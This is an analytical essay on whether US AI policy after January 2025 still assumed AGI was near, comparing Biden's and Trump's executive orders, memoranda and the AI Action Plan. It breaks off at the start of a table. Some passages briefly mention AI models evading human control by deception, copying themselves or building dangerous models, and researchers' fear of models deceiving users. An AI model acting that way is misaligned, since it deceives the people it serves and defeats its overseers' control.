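# From AI safety to AI dominance: did US policy after January 2025 still assume that AGI was near?

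## What it means for a government to plan for AGI, and what Washington assumed by January 2025

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Definitions vary and there is no agreed test for it, but the leading AI companies name it as their goal, and governments have had to decide how seriously to take them. In the United States, the question became practical after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI safety in October 2023 (Executive Order 14110, hereafter the 2023 order) and a national security memorandum on AI a year later. Donald Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, according to a note in the U.S. Code (*15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). His administration soon made "global AI dominance" the stated aim of policy.

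Some of the officials who left the White House that week expected AGI, or something close to it, before Trump's term ended. It is hard to tell from the change in language whether their successors expected it too. A government might stop talking about safety because it no longer thinks AGI is near, but it could also have several other reasons.

Policy depends on planning assumptions, which a government treats as true when it sets budgets, rules and deadlines, whether or not anyone states them. Such an assumption can be weaker than a prediction. Armies plan for wars that their generals think unlikely, because being unprepared would be so dangerous. Officials could likewise plan for AGI while privately giving it a one-in-four chance.

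### Forecast, danger and framing

"AGI is near" is a forecast, "AGI needs safeguards" is a judgment of danger, and "safety" and "competition" are framings, the terms in which officials present a policy. In practice, a government can easily change one of these without changing the others. People often assume in public debate that a government that drops the safety framing has also dropped the forecast.

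The opening paragraph of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) lists the dangers of fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation and the displacement of workers. The AI of 2023 could plausibly have caused all of these, so someone who thought AGI was a century away could have agreed with the paragraph. A person can also expect AGI within three years and still oppose testing rules, because they think the rules would slow American companies more than they would prevent harm.

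A government can also compete in AI without expecting AGI soon. In August 2025, a few weeks after the White House published an AI plan titled "Winning the Race," Trump's chief adviser on AI, David Sacks, wrote that "apocalyptic predictions of job loss are as overhyped as AGI itself," as Fortune (2025) reported.

The framing also changed less in January 2025 than the slogans suggest. Two days before the inauguration, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that Biden's senior aides worried about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but had said bluntly in private that keeping China behind came before everything else. That account relies on anonymous conversations, so it deserves some caution. But outsiders could see the same priority in public documents. Castro (2024), in *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States*, read Biden's memorandum as a sign that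 the administration took the threat of losing the global AI race seriously.

How a government expects AI to progress affects its choice of strategy. According to Georgetown Law's *Diffuse and Democratize*, people who expect sudden breakthroughs tend to see AI as a new Manhattan Project, in which whoever reaches the frontier first gains an overwhelming advantage. People who expect gradual progress care more about how widely a country spreads the technology and how well it adapts.

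### A race to AGI and a race for market share

That difference gives "winning the AI race" two meanings. In a race to AGI, the first country to build it gains a decisive advantage. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, which criticizes this view, describes it as holding that the winner's advantage is permanent, so the only rational course is to accelerate as hard as possible and deny China chips. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the view to ideas that became popular in US policy circles after ChatGPT, that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would dominate for good. The argument depends mostly on the claim of lasting dominance, because without it a country that built AGI six months after the winner would be only six months behind.

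In a race for market share, the winner is the country whose chips, models and applications most of the world uses. In September 2025, Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, said that "the metric is market share" (Axios, *How the White House defines the AI race with China*, 2025). He suggested counting the tokens, or small pieces of text, that models process on American and Chinese systems, although measuring Chinese use would be hard. Such a race has no set end point and makes sense even if AGI never arrives.

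Someone racing to AGI would see a shipment of chips to China as giving computing power to a rival, while someone racing for market share may see a sale worth making. Even the market-share case is disputed. Earlier on the afternoon of Krishnan's remarks, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had argued that such sales defeat the aim of winning market share, because even older American chips can help China improve its own models. Krishnan countered that the sales take revenue away from Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, and so slow its progress.

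Officials can also pursue market share and AGI at the same time. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told Labenz, host of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, in the summer of 2025 that he wanted the world to run on American AI and American chips. He also wanted the United States to reach AGI first, with the most advanced training runs on American soil. So an official who talks about market share has not necessarily given up on AGI. That conclusion would require evidence that officials were now willing to make sacrifices for market share rather than for a lead at the frontier.

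### Three hypotheses

After January 2025, officials could have kept the assumption that AGI might well be near but expressed it in new language, held it more strongly, or abandoned it. The table shows what one would expect to see in each case.

| Evidence | Survived | Intensified | Abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official texts | Safety wording goes; tasks aimed at much stronger models stay | Texts name AGI or superintelligence and set earlier deadlines | Texts treat AI as an industry like others; tasks aimed at future models lapse |
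| Officials' statements | Transformative AI within years, with new views on what to do | Shorter timelines and more urgency | AGI is distant, or hype |
| Testing bodies | New names, same tests for dangerous capabilities | More staff, more access, compulsory tests | Closure, or a retreat to product standards |
| Military planning | Plans leave room for systems well beyond today's | Offices and budgets devoted to AGI | Purchases of current tools only |
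| Chip exports | Firm limits on the best chips for China | Tighter limits | Sales to China, with market share as the goal |
| Reactions to stronger models | Officials use plans and staff already in place | Officials seek control before release | Surprise and improvisation, or no reaction |

These kinds of evidence differ in strength. Statements are weak evidence because officials can make them easily and suit them to the audience. Decisions about chip exports have larger consequences but are ambiguous, because an official who expects AGI soon might still sell chips to China if persuaded by Krishnan's argument about Huawei. Reactions to a powerful new model may show what officials came to believe, but they are weak evidence of what those officials believed the year before. The strongest evidence would be a major commitment that makes sense only if much stronger AI is coming soon. All three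 hypotheses compare the new government with the old one, so testing them also requires knowing how firmly the old one held the assumption.

### What the 2023 order required

The order directed over 50 federal entities to take more than 100 specific actions (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024, *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*). Much of it concerned matters such as consumer protection, civil rights and the government's own use of AI. The parts that relate to AGI are in section 4, and they depend on a definition in section 3.

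That definition covers the "dual-use foundation model," a model that has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training), is useful across many contexts, and can perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. Biden's order gives three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws across many targets; and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation." The last example is the clearest sign that the administration was considering systems beyond the chatbots of 2023.

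Companies developing such models, or intending to, had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, who held the model's weights (the file of trained parameters that is in effect the model) and how they protected both from theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Until the government wrote its own testing guidance, these reports had to cover any tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons, discover software flaws or copy itself.

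The order used computing power, or compute, as a stand-in for capability when setting out who had to report. The provisional threshold was 10^26 operations in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. By outside estimates, no model had reached 10^26 when Biden signed the order, so that threshold was meant for the next generation of models. Owners of computing clusters also had to report if a cluster could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would need 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to train a model at the 10^26 threshold.

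The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. It let Biden require companies to provide information without a new law, but because the duty rested on a presidential order, the next president could withdraw it with a signature. Section 4.2 required only information and created no license or power to halt a training run.

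The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, was responsible for testing. It had 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming and to begin work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities. The Commerce Department then set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST to do this kind of work. The Energy Department had a parallel task, and its tools had to be able to assess "near-term extrapolations of AI systems' capabilities." That requirement comes close to a planning assumption, because it meant building tests for models that did not exist yet.

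### What the 2024 memorandum told agencies to prepare for

Biden (2024), in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, looked further ahead, but cautiously. He wrote that certainty about technological change is impossible, but that the drivers of recent progress "show little sign of abating." These were better algorithms, more efficient hardware, industry's growing willingness to invest and larger sets of training data. He added that AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose." The memorandum never uses the phrase "artificial general intelligence" and gives no date for any level of capability. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2024) gave as its "fundamental premise" that advances at the frontier would matter for national security "in the near future."

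Biden's instructions show what Washington expected more clearly than the premise does. He made the AI Safety Institute the government's main point of contact for AI companies and gave it 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) before their release. The tests had to assess whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, whether it could carry out malicious behavior on its own, and whether it could "automate development and deployment of other models with such capabilities." Worrying that AI could build other dangerous AI makes little sense unless one expects systems far beyond those of 2024.

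Other agencies received related tasks. The National Security Agency had 120 days to develop the ability to run rapid classified tests of models' offensive cyber skills. The Energy Department had to be able to complete a first evaluation of a model's nuclear knowledge within 30 days of receiving the model. The Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies had to consider large-scale AI whenever they planned new computing facilities, and White House staff had to speed up permits for power lines and data centers for AI. A classified annex covered adversaries' use of AI, among other topics.

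Almost none of this was due while Biden was president. He signed the memorandum on October 24, 2024, and left office 88 days later. The 120-day deadlines fell in late February 2025, the 180-day deadlines in April, and the AI Safety Institute's first report to the president was due in July. Several agencies had to report every year for at least five years. The memorandum therefore set out work mainly for the next presidential term, and the new administration did not discard it at once.

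### Buchanan's forecast

Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, gave the plainest account of the thinking behind these documents after the change of government. In March 2025 he told Klein (2025), in the *New York Times* podcast episode *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, that he expected "extraordinarily capable AI systems" within a couple of years, "quite likely during Donald Trump's presidency." He said that the trend lines he had seen in the White House looked very clear, and that he had no company's product to promote at the time.

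Buchanan's forecast was more qualified than the episode's title. He disliked the term AGI, which he defined in the usual way as "a system capable of doing almost any cognitive task a human can do," and doubted that the next four years would quite produce one. He did expect something like it, with remarkable breadth and, in some cases, more than human ability. When Klein spoke of systems that could replace people in cognitively demanding jobs, Buchanan agreed but added "or key parts" of such jobs.

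He wanted the United States to stay ahead of China because of the economic, military and intelligence capabilities AGI would bring. But when Klein pressed him to imagine a Chinese lead, he chose what he called a narrow case, AI for intelligence analysis and for breaking into computer networks, neither of which requires AGI. He defended the limits on chip exports as a way to slow China and gain a lead that the United States could use to work on safety, and he mentioned that he had flown to Geneva to talk about AI safety with Chinese officials. He described the administration as "building a foundation" for something that would arrive after it had left office.

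### Two objections

Klein shared the forecast but was puzzled by the policies. He said people tell him that perhaps the most transformative technology in history is two or three years away, but when he asks what to do about it, "things get a little hazy." Buchanan acknowledged that nearly everything was voluntary. The closest thing to regulation was the duty to share safety test results, which some chief executives had said took one employee a day. The forecast implied enormous disruption to jobs, but Buchanan conceded that discussions of it had been more an intellectual exercise than a policy one, since any robust answer would need Congress. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* also raised the question of what taking AGI seriously would mean for policymakers.

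Buchanan answered that one can extrapolate the trend, conclude that something is coming soon, and still have no "14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. In his view, chip controls were worth having early under almost any scenario, and the AI Safety Institute would give later officials something to work with. This is a fair defense of waiting to write rules. It is weaker on jobs, because the government could have prepared options with little effort and without committing to any of them. Klein's objection therefore doesn't refute the forecast, but it suggests that the government relied on it less than one might have thought.

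Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of large language models, disputed the forecast in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, putting the chance of AGI within two to three years at "almost zero." He listed abilities that he thought AGI would need and that the models of early 2025 lacked, such as applying an abstraction reliably to cases unlike the training data, and keeping track of individuals and their properties without inventing facts. He had published the same list in 2001, and in his view nobody had found a principled solution to any of the problems on it. He thought some might be solved in the next few years, but that all of them were unlikely to be. He added that AI companies profit when governments believe AGI is close. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, reported that in a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76 percent thought scaling up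 current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey question was only about scaling and set no date, so the result counts against Buchanan's forecast only if companies had no other approach to try.

He also claimed that export controls and heavy spending on infrastructure "rest almost entirely on the assumption that AGI is nigh," which seems overstated. The Biden administration imposed its first controls on advanced chips in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, and Sullivan told Labenz that their original purpose was to deny a competitor an input to military and intelligence power. That reason holds with or without AGI. The forecast that AGI was near made the controls look more urgent and may have made them stricter.

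### How firm the assumption was

Sullivan outranked Buchanan but made a weaker claim. He told Labenz that transformative AI within a couple of years was "a distinct possibility," and that one had to base policy and strategic decisions on that possibility. Asked whether it was inevitable or certain by 2027, 2028 or even 2030, he said no, because very capable people disagreed. "So I build a planning assumption that this is distinctly possible," he said. The memorandum's phrase "may continue to become more powerful" is much closer to Sullivan's position than to Buchanan's "quite likely."

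Both men were speaking after they had left office, when having foreseen AGI made them look good, but there is earlier evidence. In 2022, Sullivan ran a planning exercise on an AI arms race with China, whose possible outcomes included the arrival of AGI, according to The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*. When a reporter asked him on January 13, 2025 to name the greatest threat to national security, he chose the "breathtaking speed" of AI over China and Russia, as the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025) reported. The Biden administration also issued a rule on chip exports and an order on data centers in its last weeks.

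The belief was weaker outside this circle. Sullivan thought that most members of Congress lacked a sense of urgency, and that the Pentagon and other security agencies were slow to adopt even existing AI. He admitted that he used AI tools much less in office than afterwards.

By January 2025, a few senior people in the White House were planning for the serious possibility of AGI-like systems within years, and one of them thought it likely. Their planning had led to orders to measure what models could do, and they used chip controls to gain time. They had not agreed on how to respond if the results were bad, and they had no plan for the labor market. A new administration could keep most of this policy by continuing to test models and restrict chips, without mentioning AGI or safety.

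## The executive orders that ended the 2023 safety policy

Trump revoked the 2023 AI order on the day of his inauguration by signing Executive Order 14148, which revoked dozens of Biden's orders and memoranda at once. He later put the total at 78 in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. The AI order is item (ggg) of section 2 in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), between an order on Covid vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions connected with the West Bank. In his opening paragraphs, Trump attacked diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism" but did not mention AI, and the rest of the document contains no argument about AI either.

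Trump also ordered his domestic and economic policy advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders. He gave his national security adviser 45 days to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda to rescind. The memoranda under review included the 2024 one on AI.

### Order 14179 and a common mistake

Trump made the argument about AI three days later, in the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Executive Order 14179. It made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance." The White House advisers for science, for AI and crypto, and for national security had to review every agency action that stemmed from the 2023 order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, as far as the law allowed. The advisers also had 180 days to write an action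 plan, and the White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.

Order 14148 revoked the 2023 order, but many writers credit Order 14179 with the revocation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) does so, as does the OECD's *Executive Order 14179* (2026), which also misdates Order 14179 to January 20. The White House caused some of the confusion. Its January 23 fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), listed the revocation among the effects of Order 14179, and Trump repeated the claim that December. But Order 14179 itself refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110," and Trump reported in a letter to the Speaker of the House on March 17, 2025, printed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), that Order 14148 had revoked the 2023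 order.

The mistake makes the revocation look like the conclusion of an argument about AI, when the argument came afterwards. It also exaggerates how much was revoked. According to the OECD's summary, Order 14179 revoked everything that agencies did under the 2023 order, but Trump had only told his advisers to review that work.

### What ended, and what was already finished

The main requirement that ended was the duty to report large training runs. The Commerce Department had put it into practice with a mandatory survey of AI developers on January 26, 2024, so it lasted just under a year. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in the Federal Register (2024) that companies report every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months. A company that dropped out of scope would have had to file seven more quarterly reports confirming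 that nothing had changed. The proposal kept the threshold of 10^26 operations for models but counted only clusters with network links of at least 300 gigabits a second, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). Biden had set the network threshold at 100.

The rule was still a proposal in October 2024, but companies had already told the Commerce Department about their red-team results, training plans and large clusters, according to the department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). The department had also gathered a consortium of about 280 members around the AI Safety Institute, signed testing agreements with two leading developers, and published guidance on the risks of generative AI. Revoking the order did not undo any of this, although the new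 reviews could. The institute was renamed later in 2025.

Biden's January 14, 2025 order on AI data centers stayed in force until Trump revoked it by executive order on July 23, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*. The national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama declared in 2015 remained in effect. Biden had used it as a basis for requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers' training runs.

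The legal power behind the reporting duty seems to have survived too. The Bureau based its survey on the Defense Production Act and on the older Order 13603, which passed the president's powers under that act to the Commerce Department. Order 13603 is not on Trump's list, so he withdrew the instruction to ask companies for this information but left the department's general authority to ask. Lawyers had questioned whether that authority extended that far, and *The AI Executive Order*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, predicted debate over whether a president could compel such disclosures by executive order. The revocation removed the immediate reason to resolve that question.

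### What the government could no longer see

Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, had wanted companies to report "every time they train a new large language model," according to *AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests*. Buchanan explained in January 2024 that the government wanted to know that systems were safe before the public got them (Carrier Management, 2024).

From January 20, 2025, this order no longer required companies to tell the federal government when they were planning a very large training run, where their clusters were, how they protected their model weights from theft, or what their unpublished safety tests had found. Officials could still read the news and talk to companies. The voluntary testing agreements also still existed, but voluntary tests cover only willing companies and models that already exist.

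How much this matters depends on how soon one expects AGI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) concedes that basing rules on what models can do would be more direct, but notes that people often discover a model's capabilities only after training, or even after release. An official who thinks the next training run might produce something close to AGI would badly want advance notice, and would want to know whether China could steal the result. If AI improves gradually over decades, the government loses less, because officials can mostly study products once they are on sale.

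Even so, the duty gave the government limited information. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that companies never had to run any particular test or report that a model had gained a particular ability, so a company that did little testing had few results to report. The threshold could also miss some advances. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that rules based on training compute are vulnerable if progress stops coming from ever larger pretraining, the first and usually most expensive stage of building a model. A company might instead get better results by letting a model reason for longer when it answers.

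The duty also ended just as models were beginning to cross its main threshold of 10^26 operations. In February 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) reported no known model above that level. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites an estimate that two publicly available models had passed it by April, and forecasts between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. The Commerce Department had therefore learned mostly about plans, and most of what the duty might have revealed was still to come.

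The Bureau's reasons for wanting the information would have suited a policy of dominance well. It argued in the Federal Register that American arms makers would need the most capable models to stay internationally competitive, and that officials had to know who was building those models to decide whether to "stimulate development." In its announcement, the Bureau linked the reports to "furthering America's technological leadership." A government racing to AGI could have used a confidential list of who was training which models and how well they guarded them.

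### The 2024 memorandum lasted until June 2026

After the 2024 election, lawyers could not tell what would happen to Biden's national security memorandum. Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) left open whether Trump would rescind, replace or keep it. LawAI, a research group on AI law, noted that Trump could rescind it on his first day but that national security policy tends to carry over from one president to the next.

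Biden's memorandum remained in place for more than sixteen months under Trump. Biden had written it to fulfill an instruction in the 2023 order, so it was subject to the review in Order 14179 as well as the national security adviser's. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded and replaced it on June 5, 2026. Biden's view that the drivers of AI progress showed little sign of abating therefore remained formally in place throughout 2025. This is weak evidence that the assumption survived. Officials may leave a memorandum in place because they agree with it or because nobody has yet replaced it, and its deadlines have little effect if no one in the White House enforces them.

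The administration replaced the old memorandum for reasons unrelated to the forecast. It complained in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) that the memorandum had imposed "ideological mandates" and made the military depend on single vendors. Trump's forecast was, if anything, firmer than Biden's. He wrote that AI "will be among the most transformative technologies to national security" in American history, and told officials to plan secure computing facilities for "next-generation AI systems operating at scale."

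The public text of the new memorandum drops Biden's list of dangers. It contains no instruction to test whether models can help with biological or chemical weapons, or can build other dangerous models. Trump instead required the AI that security agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and he defined controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. A classified annex was due within 90 days and may go further.

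Two former security officials, Nguyen and Horowitz, assessed the change in separate comments in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz, who had worked on new technologies at the Pentagon, saw "more continuity than change." Nguyen, formerly of the National Security Agency, emphasized that testing had moved from a civilian body, where it was voluntary, into the security agencies and their contracts. The privacy group EPIC was harsher, accusing the administration in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) of offering "lip service" to civil liberties. None of these judgments depends on a view about when AGI will arrive.

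### The two purpose clauses

The opening sections of the 2023 order and Order 14179 are the closest thing to a direct comparison between the two presidents' reasoning.

| | 2023 order, section 1 | Order 14179, section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | AI has potential for "both promise and peril" | America has long led in AI through free markets, research and enterprise |
| Risks | Fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, harm to workers, weaker competition, national security | Ideological bias, "engineered social agendas," existing policies that hold back innovation |
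| Time horizon | "In this moment"; no date | "A brighter future"; no date |
| Level of capability | None, though capabilities are advancing at "rapid speed" | None |
| Who must act | Government, companies, academia and civil society | Mainly the government, by removing barriers |
| Where AI's values come from | Its builders, its users and its data | Its developers, who must keep ideology out |

Neither president mentioned AGI, named a date or described a level of ability. Both worried that AI absorbs the values of the people who make it, though they feared different values. Biden remarked on how fast AI was advancing and Trump's clause did not, which is the only difference that bears on forecasts. Biden gave that speed as a reason for the United States to lead, but he was describing the pace at the time, and an observer could agree with him while expecting progress to stall a year later.

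The orders differ more in their later provisions. Biden included evading human control in his definition of a dual-use model, and he anticipated models that did not exist yet in his instructions to the Energy Department. Order 14179 has no equivalent of either. The only term it defines is AI, which it describes, using the same federal definition as Biden's order, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. This definition is broad enough to cover both spam filters and AGI. However, Order 14179 takes up less than two pages of the Federal Register and leaves almost all the substance to the action plan, so its lack of provisions for future AI is weak evidence that the White House had stopped expecting any.

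### The reasons, and what critics could answer

In its January fact sheet, the White House justified the revocation by saying that Trump was keeping a campaign promise and that Biden's "unnecessarily burdensome" requirements amounted to government control of AI development that threatened American leadership. It also said that AI had to be free of ideological bias. Route Fifty's *Trump signs AI executive order* (2025) reported that many had expected the anti-bias provisions to draw particular scrutiny.

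The complaint about burden is hard to square with the actual reporting duty, which applied to very few companies. Some of their chief executives had told Buchanan that it took one employee a day. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the 2023 order proved such reporting workable. This is fair for developers, who did report, but less clear for cloud companies' reports on foreign customers, because Biden had only told the Commerce Department to propose rules for those. The administration had a better case about where the duty might lead. Supporters of reporting hoped for more. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* asks how such requirements might grow into "a fully fledged regulatory regime." Someone who thought licensing would make America lose its lead could reasonably want to stop that process at the first step.

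The charge of ideological bias concerns the long passages on equity and civil rights in Biden's order. Section 4.2 required companies to report the results of safety tests for dangerous capabilities, and Trump could have kept that section while dropping the rest. He evidently did not value it enough to separate it from an order he had promised to repeal.

Trump's revocation of Biden's 2023 order shows very little about whether his administration expected AGI soon. An official who expected AGI by 2028 and feared losing it to China might have revoked the order to speed up American companies. One who thought AGI was hype would have revoked it as pointless, and one who had never considered the question might have revoked it because it was Biden's. Trump's failure to replace the order's reporting requirement is somewhat more informative. After keeping his promise to revoke the order, he could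 have issued a narrower requirement covering only the largest training runs. A government expecting AGI soon would have had good reason to do that, but Order 14179 did not. In June 2026, more than sixteen months after the original requirement ended, Trump asked companies to submit advanced models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, according to FedAgent's *President Trump Orders National Security Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption*.

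### The same argument against state laws

By late 2025 the administration was extending its case against AI regulation to state laws. In Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (December 11, 2025), Trump again made "global AI dominance" the aim, this time through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. He argued that fifty different sets of state rules would burden start-ups most, and that some states were forcing ideology into AI. As an example, he cited a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which he said might make models give false answers.

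The order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department 90 days to list the most onerous ones. States on that list could lose some of their federal broadband money. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a law overriding conflicting state rules, with exceptions that included child safety and states' own purchases of AI. The law firm Taft noted in *Executive Order 14365* that the order did not itself overturn any state law.

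The Commerce Department's list had to include state laws that might violate the Constitution by forcing developers to disclose information, so the administration was now examining the states' reporting requirements as well. But Trump told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. He did not specify what companies would disclose, and a standard about consumer labels would not replace a requirement to notify the government of training runs.

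One sentence in the order also resembles a forecast. Trump wrote that the country was still "in the earliest days of this technological revolution" and in a race with adversaries for supremacy. This implies that most of the change lies ahead, but not how soon it will come, and it is as consistent with a long contest over markets as with a short one over AGI. In March 2026, the White House published its framework for national legislation, which listed children, communities, creators, free speech, innovation and the workforce as its topics.

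## What the AI Action Plan assumes about future AI

Order 14179 left the substance of Trump's AI policy to an action plan, which the White House published on July 23, 2025, as *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (hereafter the Action Plan). Three officials signed it: Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP); David Sacks, the adviser on AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser. The Action Plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence and gives no date for any level of AI ability. Its signatories described it as setting out "clear policy goals for near-term execution." Dean Ball, the OSTP adviser who drafted most of it, wrote in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, on the day of its release that agencies could carry out its steps within one to three years, using money and legal powers they already had.

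The AI Action Plan is unclear about what AI will be able to do within the next three years. In some passages it describes a powerful but fairly ordinary technology, while in others it prepares for systems much more capable than those of 2025.

### AI as an ordinary technology

The AI Action Plan defines winning the AI race in terms of size. According to its introduction, whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. This is a race for market share, which a country could win without building AGI. The plan compares it to the space race, which the United States won by reaching the Moon first. The comparison fits badly because a lead in ecosystem size has no equivalent endpoint.

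Kratsios explained the thinking a week later at CSIS, a Washington think tank (*Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios*, 2025). During Trump's first term, he had traveled the world urging other governments to remove Huawei's telecom equipment. Many refused because the United States had no complete package to offer in its place. He expected the same contest over AI, with higher stakes, since governments would feed their tax files, health records and campsite permits into somebody's models. He proposed selling American chips, cloud services, models and applications as a bundle, with government financing. That argument would hold even if AI never got much better than it was in 2025.

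The Action Plan also says that the bottleneck "today" is not necessarily the supply of models or tools but "limited and slow adoption," especially in large, established organizations such as those in health care. It proposes a "try-first" culture, places where companies could test products under regulators' supervision, and studies of how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks. The government's web page for the plan, also titled *America's AI Action Plan*, adds that it is ultimately "the uses of technology that create economic growth." Someone who expected AI systems to do most office work by 2028 would probably worry less about whether hospitals were slow to buy the current ones. Still, none of this rules out AGI, and the word "today" leaves room for a different bottleneck later.

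The Action Plan's boldest forecast, in its introduction, is that AI will improve Americans' lives "by complementing their work—not replacing it." This is hard to reconcile with AGI, which could replace many of the people who now do cognitive work. It is also hard to reconcile with the plan's recommendation, a few pages later, of rapid retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI.

The AI Action Plan promises an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once." Its examples are more modest, and include new materials, new drugs and the reading of ancient scrolls that scholars had thought unreadable. Past industrial revolutions took decades, so a reader can accept the comparison without expecting anything dramatic by 2028.

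The White House also encouraged open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It argued that they help start-ups and researchers and could become global standards. It let developers decide whether to release them and did not name a level of ability above which they should hold a model back. This is odd if one expects much more dangerous models soon, because developers cannot recall weights once they have published them.

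### Preparation for stronger systems

In its pages on national security, the AI Action Plan did warn of more dangerous models soon. It said that the most powerful AI systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near ..." and it listed cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Because America leads in AI, the plan treated any danger in an American model as a preview of what adversaries will soon have. It therefore called for the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute, to test frontier models with their developers. It also told agencies to recruit leading AI researchers to keep the tests up to date.

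The AI Action Plan says that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It recommends a research program, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control, and robustness against hostile inputs. AI safety researchers have long wanted such work, often because they fear that a more capable model might deceive its users. The plan gives the narrower reason that unpredictable models are hard to use in defense and other settings where lives are at stake. It doesn't make clear whether "AI control systems" means ordinary engineering or safeguards against a model that resists its users.

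The passage on secure data centers refers more directly to the future. The Action Plan says that AI will probably handle some of the government's most sensitive data, partly because of "the vastly expanded capabilities AI systems could have in the future," so the data centers for this work must withstand attacks by the most capable foreign states. Ball said in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that this applied to data centers under contract to the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies and was not a security rule for private ones. A government racing to AGI would worry at least as much about the companies' own data centers, because a rival could steal a new model there. For those, the Action Plan recommends only in general terms that agencies work with developers to protect their innovations from hackers and insiders.

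The AI Action Plan also calls for intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier AI projects and share it with CAISI, the Energy Department and White House staff. It calls for the Pentagon to sign agreements with cloud companies giving it priority access to computing power in a national emergency. The show notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, a podcast interview from June 2026, link this last idea to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued in 2024 that AGI was plausible by 2027 and that the state would end up deeply involved in building it. In a crisis, the government could combine the nation's data centers. A more mundane explanation is that a military that depends on AI will need more computing power in a war, much as it will need more fuel. The stated aim is to be ready for "a significant conflict."

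On jobs, the White House asked the Labor Department to set up a research hub that would plan for "a range of potential AI impact levels." This would prepare agencies for several outcomes without saying which was likely. Biden's White House expected enormous disruption but had no such plan. On paper, the Trump administration therefore went further in preparing for AI's effects on jobs, even though it promised that AI would not replace workers.

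The Action Plan's biosecurity section contains one of its stricter proposals. Every institution with federal research funding would have to buy synthetic DNA and similar products only from suppliers that screen both orders and customers. The government would enforce this rule instead of relying on voluntary promises. Screening would help whether a person got dangerous knowledge from an AI model or from a textbook.

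The table sets the two kinds of passage side by side.

| Subject | AI as a powerful but ordinary technology | Preparation for much stronger systems |
|---|---|---|
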